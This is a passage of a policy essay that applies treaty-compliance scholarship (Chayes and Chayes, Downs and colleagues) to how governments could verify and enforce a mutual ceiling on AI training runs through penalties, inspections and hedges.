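A rival's initial suspicion should depend partly on why states usually break agreements. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that deliberate violations are rare and attributes most apparent violations to vague treaty language, limited capacity, and the time that social and economic changes take. Capacity matters most when a treaty aims to change private conduct. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but a state that promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions has to regulate power stations and drivers. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half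 its members had fully reported their use of the gases it covers, mostly because poorer countries lacked the expertise.

Chayes and Chayes therefore prefer help and persuasion to sanctions. They argue that treaty partners should keep asking a suspected violator for explanations and deal with each excuse in turn, until only honest failures and clear cheating are left. Their main example is a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty forbade because it stood about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced inland. The Soviet government claimed for years that the radar tracked objects in space, but eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout the dispute.

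Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that states' good record of complying with treaties proves little, because states choose which treaties to sign. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. They argue that treaties should be judged by their depth, meaning how far they make states depart from what they would otherwise have done, and that most treaties have little depth.

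States are more tempted to cheat on deeper agreements, so those agreements need larger punishments for cheating. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent. A cut of 5 percent holds if each country would punish cheating by abandoning the agreement for two periods. Even a threat to abandon it forever cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

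Some evidence outside the model supports this. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) reports on 50 environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Only ten specified a sanction, a fine or domestic enforcement, but the correlation between an agreement's depth and the strength of its enforcement was 0.74. Downs admits that the measure of depth was crude. The correlation also shows only what negotiators thought they needed, not whether the penalties worked.

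The two sides explain the same success differently. From 1954 a treaty limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but inspectors could rarely catch a captain doing it. In 1978 governments began requiring separate tanks for ballast water, and nearly every owner complied. Chayes and Chayes credit a rule that was easy to monitor. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain ships without the right certificate, at a cost of about $20,000 a day. Easy monitoring and the threat of detention were probably both necessary. A similar AI rule would require large data centres to install equipment that records how the chips are used, and would cut off chip supplies to any that did not.

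Downs and colleagues have the better argument about a ceiling on training. A ceiling would stop labs from doing something they badly want to do, so the good record of easier agreements doesn't justify low initial suspicion. For the same reason, a year of faithfully exchanging testing methods would be little evidence of whether Washington or Beijing would respect a ceiling. The managerial approach is better suited to incident reporting and to agreements that include countries with few regulators.

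Downs also doubts that states that seem unable to comply are as blameless as they look. Officials decide how much to spend on oversight, and they often find the money after a scandal, as Japan and Norway did after the propeller sales. Negotiators may leave a clause vague because they could not agree, in which case later talks will not clarify it. Rewarding violators with help can also lead other states to think that violations are not serious.

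### How hard to punish

Punishing a government for something it could not prevent is unfair and may drive it out of the agreement, but excusing every such violation invites cheating. In *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995), Downs and Rocke argue that states deliberately kept penalties weak in GATT, the world trade agreement of the time. Leaders knew that a recession might one day force them to protect an industry, so they wanted penalties high enough to discourage routine cheating but low enough that they could still break the rules occasionally.

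Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, reach a related conclusion about escape clauses, which let a country break a rule temporarily if it accepts a penalty agreed in advance. Countries use the clause constantly if the penalty is too small, but if it is too large, they hardly use it and the whole agreement may collapse. In the model, the institution verifies that the violator has borne the penalty but does not force it to. An escape clause fits trade better than AI, because a government can remove a tariff but may be unable to recall a model. It could still suit late reports or a brief overrun that the government itself discloses.

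When it is unclear whether a violation took place at all, Downs recommends a heavier penalty and a higher standard of proof. This protects innocent states from retaliation over a false alarm, though politicians who wait for more evidence risk being accused of ignoring violations. In *Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, Park (2009) examines what an impartial third party such as the World Trade Organization adds when each country has only its own unreliable evidence. A technical panel could play that role for AI.

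More proof that a training run took place, however, would not establish who wanted it. To help determine that, the rival can make punishment depend on how the government responds. Let *g* be what a government gains from a year of cheating. A penalty deters cheating if the penalty, multiplied by how much cheating raises the chance of punishment, exceeds *g*. With strong oversight, cheating raises the chance of a visible violation from 10 to 60 percent, so a penalty imposed for every visible violation must be at least 2*g*. A sincere government would incur that penalty in one year out of ten, losing an average of at least 0.2*g* a year.

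| Rule | Smallest penalty that deters | Average yearly cost to a sincere government |
|---|---|---|
| Strong oversight, punish every visible violation | 2.0*g* | 0.20*g* |
| Strong oversight, punish only if the government does not prosecute | 2.4*g* | 0.02*g* |
| Weak oversight, punish every visible violation | 5.0*g* | 2.00*g* |
| Weak oversight, punish only if the government does not prosecute | 2.6*g* | 0.11*g* |

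Under weak oversight, if a rival punished every violation, a sincere government would expect to lose twice as much from penalties as it could gain by cheating, so it would probably refuse to sign. Punishing only when the government fails to prosecute those responsible greatly reduces a sincere government's losses and still deters insincere ones. But this works only if prosecutions are hard to fake. If insincere governments prosecuted a scapegoat 80 percent of the time, the penalty needed to deter them under strong oversight would rise from 2.4*g* to about 9*g*. The agreement should therefore define an adequate response in advance, such as stopping the lab's chips within a day, opening its records to inspectors, and deleting or securing the model.

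### What a rival can do about its doubts

Direct access to the other country's data centres reduces doubt the most. If inspectors raised the chance of seeing an insincere government's violation from 60 to 90 percent, a year without a visible violation would lower suspicion from 20 percent to about 3 percent, rather than to 10 percent. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, whereas most technical methods need years of research. They assume that a well-resourced state is trying to cheat, which is right when a government might be helping its lab hide a training run. One method they favour would limit how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. The chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run elsewhere,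 and inspectors would not need to see any code. Access also brings a risk of espionage, so each side will want to admit as few inspectors as possible.

A narrower pledge needs less access. If negotiators leave out the hundred small developers and keep the five labs, the yearly chance of an involuntary violation falls from above 40 percent to under 10, and a cheating government has far fewer people to blame. The rival gives up any assurance about what the small developers do, which seems acceptable while their training runs remain far below the ceiling.

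A government held strictly responsible for its firms' violations cannot use weak control as an excuse. The table shows why a government with weak oversight would resist such a rule. A government that accepts it either is confident of its control or does not expect the rival to detect violations. Direct access makes the second explanation less likely.

Helping a government oversee its firms works only if the government is sincere. If help turned weak oversight into strong oversight, the pledge would fail in 28 cases out of 100 instead of 52, but the 20 insincere governments would still cheat. Neither Washington nor Beijing needs the other's money. The most useful help between them would be a specific tip with enough evidence for a regulator to act on, which both governments' intelligence agencies would be reluctant to give. Money and training make more sense for smaller countries that host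 data centres, preferably in instalments that depend on results, so that violations do not become a way to earn more aid.

A rival will want a hedge whatever else it negotiates, meaning preparations that limit the damage if the pledge fails. It could protect its computer networks against attacks by more capable models, or keep enough chips in reserve to resume training quickly. In the strong-oversight example, the rival misses violations by 8 of the 100 governments in a given year, so a hedge is worth buying if it costs less than 8 percent of the loss it would prevent. With inspectors who see 90 percent of violations, that threshold falls to 2 percent. Better network defences threaten nobody, but a reserve of chips and a finished plan for a larger model would look to the other government very much like preparation to cheat.
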